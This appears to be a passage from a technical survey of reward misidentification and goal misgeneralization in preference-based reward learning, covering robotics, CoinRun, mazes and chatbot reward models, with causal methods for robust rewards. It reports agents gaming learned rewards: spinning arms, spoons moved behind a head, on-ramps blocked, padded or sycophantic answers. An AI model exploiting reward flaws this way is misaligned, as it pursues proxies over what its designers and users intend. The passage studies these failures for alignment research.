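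Suppose a reward model for CoinRun gives a points for stopping at the coin and b points for stopping at the wall. People compare successful runs in ordinary levels with runs in which the agent dies and gets nothing, and they prefer the successful run 88% of the time. Training can then discover that a + b = 2, but not how to divide the 2 points:

| a (coin) | b (wall) | Ordinary level: success preferred to death | Moved coin: coin preferred to wall |
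|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three reward models would get the same score on any test made up of ordinary levels.

### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

The original CoinRun agent learned a wrong goal from a correct reward. In preference learning, the reward model itself can be wrong before any agent trains on it, even if people judge every run correctly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) uses "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences well but leads to bad behaviour when an agent optimizes it. The paper distinguishes this from goal misgeneralization, where the true reward is present throughout training.

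A misidentified reward can also make goal misgeneralization harder to prevent. Suppose the reward model gives 2 points for reaching the wall and none for the coin. In ordinary levels, where the coin is next to the wall, its scores are correct, so an agent that learns to seek the wall there has misgeneralized its goal. With the game's own reward, designers could correct the agent by adding levels with moved coins. This reward model would still reward the agent for reaching the wall in those levels, which would strengthen the mistake. Even with a perfect reward model, the agent could misgeneralize as the original CoinRun agent did with the game's own reward.

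### Accurate reward models and failed robots

Tien and colleagues made the first systematic study of reward misidentification. They describe the problem with a causal graph, simplified here:

```
causal features x      ->  true reward  ->  preference  <-  person's errors
unobserved features u  ->  true reward
nuisance features z    (correlated with x, no effect on the reward)
```

The reward model receives x and z but not u, and it can predict preferences well by relying on z.

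They tested this on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The preferences came from each task's true reward, so human inconsistency could not explain a failure. They generated 324 runs by making an expert policy act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. They compared every pair, which gave 52,326 preferences, and tested the reward model on 1,770 comparisons between other runs. They then trained agents on the learned reward and, for comparison, on the true one.

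| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor optimization did not cause the agents to fail. In Feeding, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 277 on that reward but −27 on the true reward, while the better agent scored 124 on the learned reward and 129 on the true one.

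The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. The reward model had correctly ranked runs with a folded arm below successful ones, but it also gave a small bonus for speed, because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per unit of speed. If recorded speeds never exceed 2, the bonus adds at most 0.2 per step and rarely changes which run ranks higher, but an arm that spins at a speed of 100 gets 10 per step.

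More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 preferences to 60.3% with 52,326, but made little difference in the other two tasks. HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, was an exception, since its learned reward roughly agreed with the true one when trained on at least 7,140 preferences. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the reward model's inputs.

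### Causal features, wrongly combined

In Feeding, the true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth in any direction. The learned reward depended on the signed difference between their positions instead. Let x be the number of centimetres by which the spoon is in front of the mouth:

| Position of the spoon | x | Correct reward, −\|x\| | Learned reward, −x |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the face | 10 | −10 | −10 |
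| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | −10 | −10 | 10 |

In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the true and learned rewards agree. The agent trained on the learned reward moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

The mistake was in the mechanism that connects the variable to the reward, so choosing the right variables would not have prevented it. The spoon's position relative to the mouth does cause the reward, so a method that kept only causal features would have kept it. Tien and colleagues removed the non-causal features, and in this task it didn't help. A full causal model would include the correct mechanism, but no method can learn that mechanism from runs that never go behind the head unless it already assumes something about distance. A few comparisons with the spoon behind the head could supply the missing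 information.

Itch Scratching shows that a reward model can also fail to combine causes that it observes. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all the necessary measurements but still failed, even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant features. When the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had just scratched, performance rose sharply. They suspect that the network learned simple correlations that hold throughout a run and missed a rule in which each variable matters only in certain circumstances. This result gives some support to causal representation learning, if it can produce a variable like "scratched" without anyone specifying it.

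Causes that usually occur together can also get the wrong weights. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, trained reward models on chatbot answers that had been scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. The true reward gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, but the models received only the text and the resulting preferences. When the two scores had a correlation of 0.9 in training, accuracy was 67.6% on answers like those in training and 57.8% on answers where the correlation was negative. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. The problem is realistic, since the correlation across the whole dataset is 0.63. Unlike the coin and the wall, the two scores sometimes differed, so unlimited data would have been enough to separate them.

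### What makes a learned reward worse

Tien and colleagues varied several other conditions. They measured some of the effects with the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions over a chosen set of situations and is 0 if they are equivalent. The table gives the distance between the learned and true rewards, first on the recorded behaviour and then on the behaviour that agents produced during training:

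| Change | Distance on recorded behaviour | Distance on agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.233 → 0.210 | 0.598 → 0.707 |
| Noisy instead of perfect preferences | 0.165 → 0.136 | 0.130 → 0.164 |
| Some causes hidden | 0.165 → 0.684 | 0.309 → 0.699 |

With a larger network or noisy preferences, the learned reward scored better on the recordings but led to worse behaviour, so a designer who checked only the recordings would have chosen the wrong model. The noise was small, since the simulated person gave the wrong answer in less than 3% of comparisons. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% that had trained on less data.

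Performance fell most when the reward model could not observe a cause of the reward. In Feeding, the robot succeeded 4.0% of the time when the reward model could not observe the food, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. When the reward model could observe the food, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. That rate is far above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so results on this task seem to depend heavily on the details of training. An agent that couldn't observe the food but trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the agent itself did not need to see the food.

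Irrelevant features mattered most in Reacher, where performance fell almost linearly as the researchers gave the reward model more of them. In Itch Scratching, irrelevant features also pushed the agent further from the recorded behaviour. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, was 8.6 without these features and 18.7 with them.

### Why optimization finds the errors

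A learned reward's test accuracy is an average over recorded runs, but reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, including behaviour that nobody recorded. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes this effect for both learned and handwritten rewards. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy reward correlates with the true reward. In the paper's traffic simulation, average car speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. Agents trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let cars on the highway go faster while other cars waited indefinitely.

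Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward. Measuring both changes in standard deviations under the base policy:

change in true reward ≥ (change in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

The quantity χ² measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's. Suppose r = 0.9 and the proxy rises by 2. If χ² = 9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.77. If χ² = 100, the lower bound is −2.6, so the true reward may have fallen. If the agent does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no lower bound.

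This suggests penalizing an agent for departing from familiar behaviour. Tien and colleagues tried a KL penalty, estimated by a second network trained to distinguish recorded behaviour from the agent's, and performance got worse. The agent seems to have exploited errors in the second network, which stayed fixed while the agent trained. Laidlaw and colleagues kept retraining their second network and penalized χ² divergence instead of KL. In the traffic simulation, true reward (in thousands) was −57.38 without a penalty and −1.15 with the best penalty, compared with −2.28 for the base policy. Such a penalty would keep the spoon away from the back of the head, but it also discourages good behaviour that is merely unfamiliar.

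Designers can miss a bad reward if they look only at the agent that helped to produce it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained an agent and a reward model together on HalfCheetah, then used the reward model to train new agents. The longer the original agent practised between rounds of data collection, the better it became and the worse the new agents did. With the most practice, the comparisons used to train the reward model contained mostly good runs. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model therefore guided untrained agents poorly. So even HalfCheetah's simple reward is hard to learn from a narrow set of runs.

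A wrong reward can also produce good behaviour by luck. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a grid world where the learned reward relied on a spurious feature. Adding a second goal block greatly changed the learned reward's outputs, but agents trained on that reward still earned almost as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward.

### Coloured cubes and chatbots

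A newer experiment resembles the choice between the coin and the wall more closely. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated a robot that should always handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task the larger cube had a fixed colour, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. These are the accuracies of ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models, before any attempt at a causal remedy:

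| Task | Measurements: same colours | Measurements: swapped | Images: same colours | Images: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

An accuracy of 5.3% means the model almost always preferred the cube of the familiar colour. Models that received numerical measurements did much better than models that received images, which is consistent with the idea that separate variables help. But the measurements were not enough, since the "pick up" model that received them was right only about half the time after the swap.

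Reward models for chatbots have a similar problem. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied reward models that write an explanation before choosing the better of two answers. A model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a bad presentation, but give its bullet points as the reason. The researchers used two reward models to train the same chatbot:

| Reward model | Accuracy on three benchmarks | Correct choices with a faulty explanation | Trained chatbot |
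|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1%, 87.9%, 65.2% | 40.0%, 20.1%, 36.9% | kept improving |
| RRM-32B | 74.7%, 88.5%, 65.1% | 59.0%, 36.7%, 62.4% | got much worse |

Across a small group of reward models, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the trained chatbot's performance was only 0.22 to 0.38. When Lai and colleagues counted a choice as correct only if the explanation was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. This is good evidence that accuracy alone is a poor guide to the chatbot's performance, and *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. It is weaker evidence about what caused the reward models' choices, because a written explanation need not reveal which features determined a choice, and because another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the explanations against references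 it had written itself.

Users' preferences can also be correlated with the questions they ask, because in many datasets users write their own questions and then judge the replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of doctors, who ask more specialized questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. They simulated one group of users who cared about helpfulness and another who cared about harmlessness. When each group asked only its own kind of question, reward models predicted a group's preferences on the other group's kind of question with less than 55% accuracy, barely better than chance.

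### Choosing which runs to compare

If a few of the recorded runs separate the rival features, a learner can look for those runs. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests this idea on Confusing Minigrid, six small grid-world tasks. "Offline" means the reward model learns from a fixed collection of runs. In three tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent always walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water coincides with success, and a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. In the other three, the goal usually has the same position or colour in training but not in the test.

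Their method, IMPEC, first trains a reward model that keeps a range of plausible weights for its network. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick the run whose place in a ranking would tell it most about the weights.
2. Ask for comparisons until it finds that place.
3. Add every comparison that the ranking implies. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.
4. Train the reward model on the enlarged set.

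A comparison between runs is informative only if the rival goals predict different answers, so the choice of runs matters. Ranking the runs reduces the number of answers needed. A simple sort needs at most about 120 answers to put 30 runs in order, and the order implies all 435 comparisons between them.

Chen and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulated answers, 300 or 600 depending on the task, and trained agents on the resulting rewards. The averages are over five training runs, and the p-value is for the hypothesis that IMPEC is better:

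| Task | Average return, random comparisons | Average return, IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

The improvement is promising but statistically weak. In a separate test with 25 training runs per method, IMPEC failed twice, while random comparisons and active selection without the ranking each failed six times. Choosing informative comparisons was therefore not enough by itself. Random comparisons needed ten times as much data to become as consistent as IMPEC.

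Chen and colleagues also drew the preferences for one task as a graph, with a node for each run and an edge for each comparison. IMPEC's graph had 791 edges between 405 runs, while the graph for random comparisons had 594 edges between 538 runs. The researchers suspect that a better-connected graph makes learning easier but have not shown it. With ranking, one wrong answer can misplace a run and imply many more wrong comparisons, but the simulated answers contained little noise.

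IMPEC can only choose among existing runs, so it could not distinguish the coin from the wall if the two coincided in every run. Tien and colleagues instead tried collecting new runs from the agent as it trained. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons involving ten new runs, then updated the reward model and the agent. These comparisons should have exposed behaviour that the learned reward overrated, but in this preliminary test the agent still performed poorly, even though the reward model predicted preferences accurately.

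## Reward models built to ignore non-causal features

Training on extra comparisons did not stop Tien and colleagues' reward model from relying on the wrong features. Several groups have since tried to build reward models, mostly for chatbots, that ignore such features. For example, people often prefer the longer of two answers, partly because longer answers tend to be more complete. A reward model trained on their choices may then reward length itself, and a chatbot trained on its scores will pad its answers.

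To separate quality from length, a reward model needs some information about which one it should reward. Designers can name a feature to ignore, have a language model edit the answers, or ask people for their reasons. Some methods use only the labels, the record of which answer people preferred.

### Penalties for a named feature

A reward is counterfactually invariant to length if an answer would get the same score had its length been different. Let T(z) be the prompt and answer as they would have been with length z. Then, for any two lengths z and z',

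r(T(z)) = r(T(z'))

It is hard to train for this directly, because nobody has the 50-word version of a 100-word answer that is otherwise the same. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, therefore enforce a consequence of invariance. In their causal diagram, an invariant reward must be statistically independent of length, so short and long answers should have the same distribution of scores. They sort the answers into bins by length and penalize differences between the bins:

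```
loss = preference loss
       + λ · (sum over pairs of bins of  MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other))
```

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ is the weight of the penalty. A "conditional" version compares the bins separately for preferred and rejected answers.

Independence is a weaker requirement than invariance. Suppose half the answers of every length are good, and a reward model gives high scores only to good short answers and bad long ones. Its scores have the same distribution at every length, so the independence penalty is zero, even though changing a short answer to a long one of the same quality would reverse its score. The preference loss is the only part of the training objective that penalizes this model.

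The penalty can also penalize a correct reward. If 80% of long answers are good but only 20% of short ones are, a model that gives 1 to good answers and 0 to bad ones will average 0.8 on long answers and 0.2 on short ones. The penalty pushes these averages together. In ordinary CoinRun levels, a reward that is independent of stopping at the wall is also independent of stopping at the coin, so the penalty would remove the reward's dependence on both.

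Wang and colleagues tested four biases. For sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. For concept bias, they altered collections of reviews so that every positive review was linked to one concept, such as food. For discrimination, they measured how much a person's age, race and gender affected decisions such as who gets priority for a kidney transplant. The table gives some of the results after training a language model on each reward model:

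| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 answers contained the phrase | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Bias from mentions of price, Yelp (0 is best) | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy on film reviews that mention music, IMDB | 74.0% | 88.4% | 55.7% |
| Average effect of age, race and gender (0 is best) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

For length, models trained with either penalty did better than models trained with an ordinary reward model and a simple deduction for long answers. The penalties clearly reduce the biases they target, but the conditional version made the IMDB classifier much less accurate and the Yelp classifier more accurate. The sycophancy test measured reliance on a phrase more than willingness to flatter, because the user in each prompt proposed the correct answer and the phrase was therefore true.

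The causal information in this method comes from the designers, who have to name each feature the reward model should ignore. A chatbot that no longer gets higher reward for long answers could still get higher reward for bullet points if the designers didn't name that feature.

### Training pairs that a language model edits

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, list the features that should matter instead of the ones that shouldn't. Their method, Crome, adds artificial comparisons to the human ones:

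1. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer to the question good, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of these qualities, changing as little else as it can. The better version gets the "preferred" label.
3. The method also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
4. It keeps the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

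If Δ is the difference between the scores of two tied answers, the loss for the pair is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ(Δ) is the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the first answer. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The training data includes ties because an edit can change more than the intended feature. A clearer version of an answer may also be longer, so the edited pair alone could teach the reward model to prefer length. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, neither is useful, and the tie teaches the model not to reward the extra length. This discourages a preference for length but does not rule it out. A reward equal to relevance times length would satisfy every tie, because it gives all irrelevant answers zero, but would still favour the longer of two equally relevant answers.

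Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes and tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. A nine-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly was 81.2% accurate with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM (a rival method that also adds artificial pairs), and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the gain over RRM was in safety (74.7% to 87.1%) and reasoning (87.3% to 94.4%). With a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, Crome was more accurate overall, but RRM did better on difficult chat questions (69.2% against 65.8%).

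reWordBench is more relevant to spurious features because it alters comparisons without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The larger Crome model did better than RRM under 21 of 23 alterations, although it had not trained on any of them. Srivastava and colleagues also had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and let each reward model pick one. With four answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28.1% of cases and the ordinary model's in 13.9%, with ties in the rest. With 32 answers, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Crome's lead with 32 answers is encouraging, because a larger choice gives a flawed reward model more chances to pick a bad answer that it overrates. But picking from a set of answers is a much milder test than reinforcement learning, which led Tien and colleagues' robot arm to spin.

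Their theoretical analysis suggests why listing good qualities may be more practical than listing bad ones. The error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of real causes and grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. But the proof assumes that the edits are perfect and that the causal features don't affect the spurious ones. Length violates the second assumption whenever an answer has to be longer to be clearer.

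Crome gets its causal information by having a language model judge which qualities make an answer good. If the language model omits a quality, no edited pair will teach it to the reward model, and if it wrongly includes a confident tone, Crome will train the reward model to score confident-sounding answers higher.

### Reasons as directions

People can supply this information by saying why they prefer something. In an experiment with coloured cubes, Hwang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models often favoured the familiar colour over the larger cube. Their remedy, ReCouPLe, pairs each comparison with a short reason, such as "the cube is larger".

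A trainable encoder turns a robot's run into a list of numbers, φ. A fixed language model turns the reason into a list ψ and the task description into a list θ. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

```
reason part  =  (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ
remainder    =  φ − reason part
reward       =  (reason part)·θ + (remainder)·θ
```

Take a two-number example with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). If run A has φ = (3, 1) and run B has φ = (1, 2), the rewards are:

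| Run | From the reason part | From the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

If the person prefers A, training increases A's lead in the reason part and makes the two remainders more equal. A looser version requires only that the reason part explain more of the preference than the remainder does. Both versions also limit the reason part's share of the total reward to keep it from absorbing everything else that matters for the task.

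Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods after a shift, and up to twice the policy performance on new tasks. The clearest results are for image input with swapped colours. These are the accuracies of reward models trained on all four cube tasks together:

| Task | Without reasons | ReCouPLe, strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 86.7% | 100% |
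| Place | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 58.7% | 98.0% |

Much of the benefit remained when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. With numerical measurements as input, accuracy on "pick up" after the swap was then 78.3%, compared with 82.0% when every comparison had a reason and about 50% for an ordinary model. On a new task, moving an object without a wall in the way, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 66.3% after training on three related tasks.

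The method needs varied comparisons as well as reasons. The language model already encodes the meaning of "larger", but the encoder must learn which part of the image the word refers to. If the larger cube were red in every comparison, the encoder could record redness in the direction of the reason and still satisfy every part of the loss. In the experiments, the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so neither colour could explain the same reason across all four. Reversing the colours helped even without reasons, since ordinary models did far worse on "pull" and "pick up" when trained on a single task.

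ReCouPLe therefore gets its causal information from the reasons given for preferences and from tasks where the spurious feature goes with the rejected option instead of the preferred one. It does not protect against a feature that always accompanies the stated reason. A computer program wrote the reasons in these tests, and people may give vague or mistaken ones.

### Guessing the question from the answer

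A chatbot's prompt contains some information about which features of an answer should affect its reward. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from an answer. Their method, CARP, uses four answers to each training prompt, because features the answers share are more likely to reflect the prompt than one writer's style. CARP then uses the decoder's error on each answer to adjust the reward model's training in favour of answers that fit their prompts.

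The decoder ranked an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It did no better than chance at distinguishing answers people had preferred from those they had rejected, so it measures relevance rather than quality. With CARP, the larger reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. A good refusal may have little in common with a harmful request, so the decoder can rate it as off-topic.

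Lu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong answers on the right topic can also get good ratings. Their theory assumes that stylistic features are independent of the prompt. If history questions always got long answers, length would help the decoder recognize a history question, so it would count as relevant.

### Separating causes using only the labels

The most ambitious method tries to do without a list, edits or reasons. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, present CausalRM, which splits a language model's internal summary of a prompt and answer into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512. The reward depends only on the causal part. Four further terms in the training objective shape the split:

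- **A bottleneck on the causal part** charges for the information it carries, so that it keeps little beyond what predicts people's preferences.
- **A similar charge on the non-causal part** stops it from growing without limit.
- **An adversary** tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the adversary fail.
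- **A reconstruction term** requires the two parts together to preserve the original summary.

Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and with rivals, of which GoalRM was usually the strongest. In each cell, the first figure is for data like the training data and the second for other datasets:

| Measure | Ordinary | GoalRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, mathematics | 67.9%, 83.0% | 68.3%, 82.2% | 70.1%, 85.6% |
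| Reward model accuracy, dialogue | 70.6%, 59.7% | 71.1%, 60.7% | 72.3%, 62.3% |
| Correct answers after reinforcement learning, mathematics | 67.8%, 83.1% | 72.5%, 88.5% | 74.0%, 89.6% |

In dialogue, a language model acting as judge rated the CausalRM chatbot better than the ordinary one in 54.8% of cases and worse in 12.1%, with ties in the rest.

To measure sensitivity to length, the researchers grouped correct mathematical solutions by length and compared the average rewards. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 with CausalRM, 0.09 with a penalty like that of Wang and colleagues, and 0.12 with ODIN, a method built to remove length bias. In another test, they changed only the final answer of a solution. When this made a correct answer wrong, CausalRM lowered the reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that CausalRM depends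 more on the right feature in mathematics. However, the labels came from checking the solutions, so human preference for long answers had not affected them.

Yang and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as another name for reward hacking, but their method corrects only the reward model, not the goal that a chatbot learns from it.

### What makes the causal part causal

CausalRM's objective trains the causal part to predict the labels as well as possible for the information it carries, whether or not that information reflects what caused the labels. The adversary removes predictive features from the non-causal part but does not remove spurious ones from the causal part. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in every training pair. Length then predicts the labels perfectly, so the adversary drives it out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction term still requires the model to keep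 length somewhere, so it has to go in the causal part. Quality predicts the labels equally well, so the preference loss doesn't determine whether the reward follows length, quality or a mixture.

A few pairs in which the shorter answer is better would settle the matter if the model could judge quality perfectly, because length would sometimes be wrong and quality never. Suppose instead that it misjudges which answer is better in 10% of pairs, while it can measure length exactly. If the two kinds of error are independent, the best predictor adds up two score differences, each equal to the logarithm of the odds that the feature is right:

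| Pairs where the better answer is shorter | Score for being longer | Score for looking better | Chance of preferring a longer answer that looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | unlimited | 2.20 | 100% |
| 2% | 3.89 | 2.20 | 84% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 2.20 | 21% |

When 2% of the pairs separate length from quality, a model that relies more on length than on quality fits the labels better. A bottleneck does not correct this, because length takes little information to store and predicts the labels well. Designers could give those pairs more weight, but only if they already knew that length was the feature to separate.

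One experiment turned out better than this argument would suggest. Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, so when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one about 94% of the time. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase was equally common in both kinds of answer. Compared with training on unaltered data, training on the altered data lowered accuracy by 11.4 percentage points for the ordinary model and 1.7 for CausalRM. They attribute CausalRM's smaller drop to its non-causal part, which gives the model a place to encode irrelevant variation. But the phrase predicted the labels, so the adversary should have removed it from that part. Removing the adversary made the results worse, and it is unclear why.

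Yang and colleagues also prove that a method of this kind can recover the true causal part, up to a reversible relabelling. The proof assumes several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and a learned causal part whose distribution is the same in all of them. This is close to the assumption behind invariant risk minimization. But CausalRM trains on one pooled dataset and its objective doesn't use environments, so training doesn't force the learned part to have the same distribution in each one.

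Even a training objective that uses multiple environments would, like invariant risk minimization, keep a feature that predicts the labels equally well in all of them. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026), a position paper that blames reward hacking on a failure to learn causes, includes a proof that relies on counting any invariant predictor as causal. By that standard, answer length is causal if longer answers win in every environment.

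Length may also be a cause in the ordinary sense. If people choose an answer partly because it is long, lengthening it changes the label, and an experiment on the people who compare answers would confirm this. Wang and colleagues include this effect in their diagram as an arrow from the spurious feature to the label. They call length spurious because it does not belong in the reward that designers want, and a footnote defines "true" causality as what the user believes to be true. A method that learns only from labels cannot identify that belief from them.

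## Which goal is learned when several fit, and how training can change it

When a reward fits several goals equally well, training produces an agent that pursues one of them, or some mixture. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) used small mazes to study which goal an agent ends up with. During training, each maze held one goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent saw the maze as an image, earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. When the object is always a red cross, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" earn the same reward.

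The goal objects came in three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object, which gave 108 agents for the main analysis. They later added agents whose mazes also held a worthless object, for a total of 298. In the test, every agent ran through 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen.

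The agents' preferences were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the agent's choice between two objects from the difference in their scores. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since an agent that had only pursued one object at a time could have acted erratically when it met two.

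### Salient features and earlier goals

Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red things to diamonds, and in Koch and colleagues' maze, an agent trained on a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the convolutional networks they used. Koch and colleagues also used convolutional networks, yet their agent favoured colour, so the particular objects probably matter too.

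An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still pursued blue things and diamonds. When the two training objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second object's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It describes each agent by a few hidden numbers, which roughly say how much the agent values each colour and shape:

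```
value of an object  =  value of its colour + value of its shape
chance of reaching it when it is alone  =  e^value / (1 + e^value)
```

The model simulates training by raising the value of the training object towards a fixed target. Each feature takes a share of the increase in proportion to how fast the network learns it. In the fitted model, the target is about 1.43 and the learning speeds are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses. A simplified calculation, which starts all values at zero and ignores effects of one feature on another, gives:

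| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red crosses | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In the last row, red is already worth 0.80 when the second stage begins, so only 0.63 is left for red and crosses to share. Crosses end with less than half the value they have for an agent trained on red crosses alone. Diamonds keep their value from the first stage because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

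The full model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% when Brown and Young disregarded runs that reached neither object. A version that ignored the first stage of training scored 77.28% and 71.69% on the same two measures. A version that ignored only the order of the stages scored 87.10% on the first measure, so order mattered less. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted two-stage agents better than the alternatives did. These results are good for such a simple model, but they come from one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one training run per agent.

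An agent cannot determine its designers' intended goal from learning speed or training history. If it received colour and shape as separate variables, the speed at which it learns each might change, and so might the feature it ends up pursuing. There is no general reason to expect the new feature to be the intended one.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment where they could specify some goals to the agent but not others. They found that agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often for no apparent reason, and suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. This is compatible with Brown and Young's scores, which summarize 100 mazes per pair. An agent that goes to the cross 70% of the time might be choosing based on each maze's layout, so a designer could know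 its average preference without knowing what it will do in the next maze.

### Training on the levels with the highest regret

Designers can also change the training so that the wrong goal no longer fits. Adding a few levels with randomly placed coins did this in CoinRun, but ordinary training may barely respond to such rare levels. In the minimax regret method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a program called an adversary chooses the levels, searching for those where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary keeps choosing levels with the coin away from the wall until the agent learns to fetch it.

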